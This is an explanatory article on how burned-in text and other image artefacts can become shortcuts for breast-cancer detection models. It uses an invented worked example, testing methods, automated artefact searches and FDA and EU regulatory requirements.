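In the hypothetical case, the team finds a short printed code from North's follow-up clinic using a text detector and four such samples. The team then counts how often the code appears in the whole dataset.

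| Hospital and scanner | Years | Cancer images with the code | Other images with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, older | 2012–2017 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 1,400 |
| North, newer | 2018–2024 | 360 of 400 (90%) | 440 of 3,000 (15%) |
| South, older | 2012–2017 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 5,600 |
| South, newer | 2018–2024 | 0 of 300 | 0 of 9,000 |

A rule that only looks for the code has an AUC of 0.67 on the whole dataset, but 0.88 on images from North's newer scanner. Breaking the results down by scanner shows where the shortcut is strongest and gives the team a clue to its origin.

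### Masks and redaction boxes

Breast segmentation software marks the pixels that belong to the breast, so a developer can black out everything else. This removes most printed labels, whether or not a text detector found them. It doesn't remove anything that overlaps the breast in the image, including skin markers and biopsy clips, the small pieces of metal that doctors leave where they sampled a suspicious spot.

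The developer needs a separate detector for these objects. Schueppert and colleagues trained one on mammograms that had an average AUC of 0.993 and found 756 images with close-up equipment that the dataset's tags had missed. They did not train it to recognise biopsy clips.

Redaction can create a new shortcut if a hospital applies it to only some images. Suppose staff cover the names on scanned films, which make up 40% of the cancer images and 5% of the others. This hides the names, but a network can still recognise the films because the redaction box is perfectly even and easy to detect against their grainy background. A rule that predicts cancer whenever it finds a box would have an AUC of 0.675.

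Removing the box later doesn't restore what was underneath. *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* explains that the X-ray equipment writes the text into the image before sending it to the archive, so no clean original exists. *From Redaction to Restoration* (2026) proposes filling in the redacted area with a network. The filled area should look more natural than a box, but if only some images need filling in, the repair may leave traces that another network can learn.

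A safer approach is to treat every image the same way. *VinDr-Mammo*, the Vietnamese collection, blacked out a rectangle at each corner because the corners contained view markers and sometimes patients' names. The size of the rectangles was chosen from a subset of the images, so some text may have survived. Still, this probably removed most of the text from one of the three collections Pathak and colleagues used, which is another reason their models might not have learned text prototypes.

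### Inspecting the prototypes

For each prototype with a non-zero weight, the reviewer should open the whole source image, because a tightly cropped patch may not show that a few bright strokes belong to a label. The reviewer should then look at the prototype's strongest matches, for example the best 100, each from a different woman. A random sample of weaker matches is also useful, since these can add to the score.

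The breast mask allows a simple calculation:

share outside = matches centred outside the breast / matches examined

Unlike activation precision, this check doesn't need a radiologist's markings. A high share outside the breast mask warrants a closer look but doesn't prove a fault. The prototype may show harmless background, or the imprecise maps that choose the patch may have placed it slightly off the breast. A low share doesn't rule out a fault, because a skin marker lies within the mask, and a nearby label can influence a prototype whose patch shows only tissue.

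In the invented model, 18 of the 20 prototypes each have at most four of their 100 best matches outside the breast. One malignant prototype has 97, nearly all of which show the clinic code. Another has 38. Its ten best matches all show masses with spiky edges, so a reviewer who stopped at ten would have approved it. The code appears repeatedly further down the list.

The team now knows that one prototype matches text and another matches both text and tumours, but it doesn't yet know how many diagnoses these prototypes change.

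### Erasing and adding the code

The tester erases a label by replacing it with background from the same image, and adds one by copying it from another image at the same size, brightness and position. The tester then compares each altered image with its own original, which can reveal small effects that a comparison between different patients would miss.

Altering an image can itself disturb a network, as blacking out the lungs may have done. A tester can check for this by replacing a piece of empty background the same size as the label. Adding a meaningless row of letters shows whether the network responds to that particular label or to print in general. If a missing marker seems to raise the cancer score, the tester should test this by adding the marker to images that lack it.

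The team tests the model on 2,000 new women from North and South, 100 of them with cancer. The code appears on 36 of the cancer images and 44 of the others. The model recommends recalling a woman for further tests if her score is above a fixed threshold.

| Test images | AUC | Women with cancer recalled | Other women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.93 | 78 of 100 | 185 of 1,900 |
| Code erased from every image | 0.90 | 68 of 100 | 171 of 1,900 |
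| Code on every image | 0.90 | 94 of 100 | 760 of 1,900 |

Erasing the code lowers the AUC by only 0.03, but the model misses ten more cancers, all in women who had already been to the follow-up clinic. New screening images at West have no such code, so the second row better predicts how the model will perform there.

The AUC is the same as with the code erased, as expected when a label appears on every image, but the model recalls 589 more women who don't have cancer. A tester who recorded only the AUC would conclude that the code did no harm.

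This test covers only markings that someone has thought of. It would not reveal that the model also relied on how North's scanner processes images.

### Subgroups and outside hospitals

Testers should report results separately for each hospital, scanner, exam type and common marking, since a combined AUC can hide a shortcut. A shortcut can make a group's results look unusually good, though testers usually look for groups in which the model does badly. In the invented test, the AUC is 0.96 for images from North's newer scanner, which carry the clinic code, and 0.90 for the rest.

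The number of recalls matters as well as the AUC. Schueppert and colleagues found an AUC of 0.86 for mammograms without artefacts, 0.79 for those with triangular skin markers and 0.72 for those with breast implants. The drop for triangular markers looks moderate even though the model classified almost every image with one as positive.

Tsue and colleagues used two other tests that can expose a shortcut even if every subgroup has a good AUC. One calculates the AUC for British cancers against American non-cancers, then for American cancers against British non-cancers. The difference between the two AUCs shrank from 0.367 to 0.092 when they trained on equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers from each country.

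The other test measures how well a simple classifier can identify an image's source from the cancer model's internal features. After the same change in training, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.872 to 0.692 for country but rose from 0.669 to 0.723 for scanner model. The features may contain this information without the cancer model's score depending on it. Even so, the rise is a reason to repeat all the tests after correcting one shortcut, because the correction can strengthen another.

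Testing the model at an outside hospital can reveal whether it relies on clues that nobody has thought to check for. The test should use exams that were not used to train the model or choose its threshold, and ideally the hospital's scanners and labels should differ from those in the training data. If the hospital has the same equipment and practices, its images may contain the same clues, and the test could miss them.

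West tests the invented model on 2,000 exams, none with the clinic code. The model recalls 61 of the 100 women with cancer and 228 of the 1,900 without, and its AUC is 0.85. With only 100 cancers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, so the model may find as many cancers at West as it did in the test with the code erased. But it recalls 12% of the women without cancer, compared with 9% in that test, and this increase is unlikely to be due to chance. The clinic code cannot explain the increase, but differences between scanners or patients might.

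### Release, edit or retrain

The team should not release the invented model as it is. Its 78% detection rate depended partly on a code that will not appear on the images of women at West, and a hospital that printed a similar code on every image could recall 40% of healthy women.

The team tries editing the model first because it is quicker than retraining. They switch off the text prototype, then also the mixed one. After each change, they refit the last layer on images without the code and set the threshold so that the model recalls 171 women without cancer when no image has the code.

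| Version | Women with cancer recalled, no codes | Other women recalled, no codes | Other women recalled, code on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 of 100 | 171 of 1,900 | 760 of 1,900 |
| Text prototype off | 67 of 100 | 171 of 1,900 | 329 of 1,900 |
| Text and mixed prototypes off | 58 of 100 | 171 of 1,900 | 176 of 1,900 |

Switching off the text prototype barely reduces the model's performance but leaves much of the code's influence. Switching off the mixed prototype as well removes nearly all of that influence, but the model then misses ten more cancers, because that prototype also recognised spiky masses. The team should therefore retrain the model. If switching off the text prototype alone had been enough, the team could have released the edited model after another test at West.

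Before retraining, the team should black out everything outside the breast on every image and train on equal numbers of cancers and non-cancers from each hospital. The new model will have different prototypes, so the team will need to repeat the inspection. The team should also add the code to raw images before the software masks them, because masking may not remove a label that touches the breast. The problem at West may remain, and if the team has used the first set of West exams to adjust the model, the next test there will need new ones.

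### Automated searches for artefacts

Software can make it easier to find markings that no one has listed. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tried several such methods on skin photographs, images from inside the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms. They used conventional networks without prototypes.

One method calculates a heatmap for each image, groups similar heatmaps, and shows a person the unusual groups. If a model recognises some melanomas by the ruler in the photograph, those images may form their own group. A related method groups the network's internal features instead of the images.

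After a person has identified some images with an artefact, the software looks for more. It calculates a direction **h** in the network's feature space that separates these images from the rest, and gives every other image x the score

bias score = **h** · **a**(x)

where **a**(x) is the list of internal features for that image. The person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and repeats the process. For each artefact, the result is a list of affected images that a developer can use in the table of markings.

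The experiment closest to burned-in text used the digestive-tract images. Pahde and colleagues added a timestamp to 10% of the training images that showed disease, then trained three networks. The bias score distinguished test images with the timestamp from those without it at an AUC of 0.93 to 1.00, depending on the network and layer. Pacemakers in chest X-rays were harder to detect, with AUCs from 0.70 to 0.98.

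The researchers also added the timestamp to every test image, including those without disease. The share of healthy images that the networks classified as diseased rose from 2% to 39% for VGG16, from 2% to 48% for ResNet-50, and from 1% to 70% for a vision transformer. The researchers then tried to repair the networks. One method penalises sensitivity to the timestamp's pixels, and another to the direction **h**.

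| Network | Accuracy, no timestamp added | Accuracy, timestamp on every image | After the pixel repair | After the direction repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 97% | 67% | 96% | 95% |
| ResNet-50 | 97% | 62% | 82% | 96% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 42% | 54% | 42% |

The last two columns also give accuracy with the timestamp on every image. Both repairs worked well on VGG16 but helped little with the vision transformer, the network that relied most on the timestamp. A simpler edit, which subtracts the unwanted direction without retraining, lowered VGG16's accuracy on images without the timestamp from 97% to 78%, probably because it also removed useful information.

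The search can fail in the same cases. One method sorts a network's explanations into typical patterns, but it found no pattern for the vision transformer that focused mainly on the timestamp. The artefact was so common in the heart recordings that the affected ones looked like a normal group. Pahde and colleagues say that experts still have to decide which findings are faults. Their methods can add items to a reviewer's list, but finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no shortcut.

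### What the FDA and the EU require

In the United States, software that analyses medical images generally counts as a medical device. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) explains that such software does not qualify for the exemption for tools that support doctors' decisions. It also reports that on 7 January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

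The most relevant document is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), published in January 2025 and still listed as a draft in July 2026. It recommends what manufacturers should submit before they market a device that uses AI, and how they should design, develop and maintain the device. As a draft with non-binding recommendations, it cannot require manufacturers to check for burned-in text. That may change, since *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

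A manufacturer may also need to correct a text prototype after release. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), covers changes that a manufacturer describes in advance. Such a plan could specify which prototypes the manufacturer may switch off and which erasure and insertion tests the edited model must pass.

In the EU, Article 10 of the AI Act sets data rules for high-risk AI systems, including medical devices whose safety an outside body must assess. Developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could affect people's health, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The data must also be representative enough for the intended use. The article does not mention burned-in text, but the examination would probably have to cover a printed label that is far more common on cancer images.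 As of October 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices, which remained subject to the general safety and performance requirements of the EU's Medical Device Regulation.
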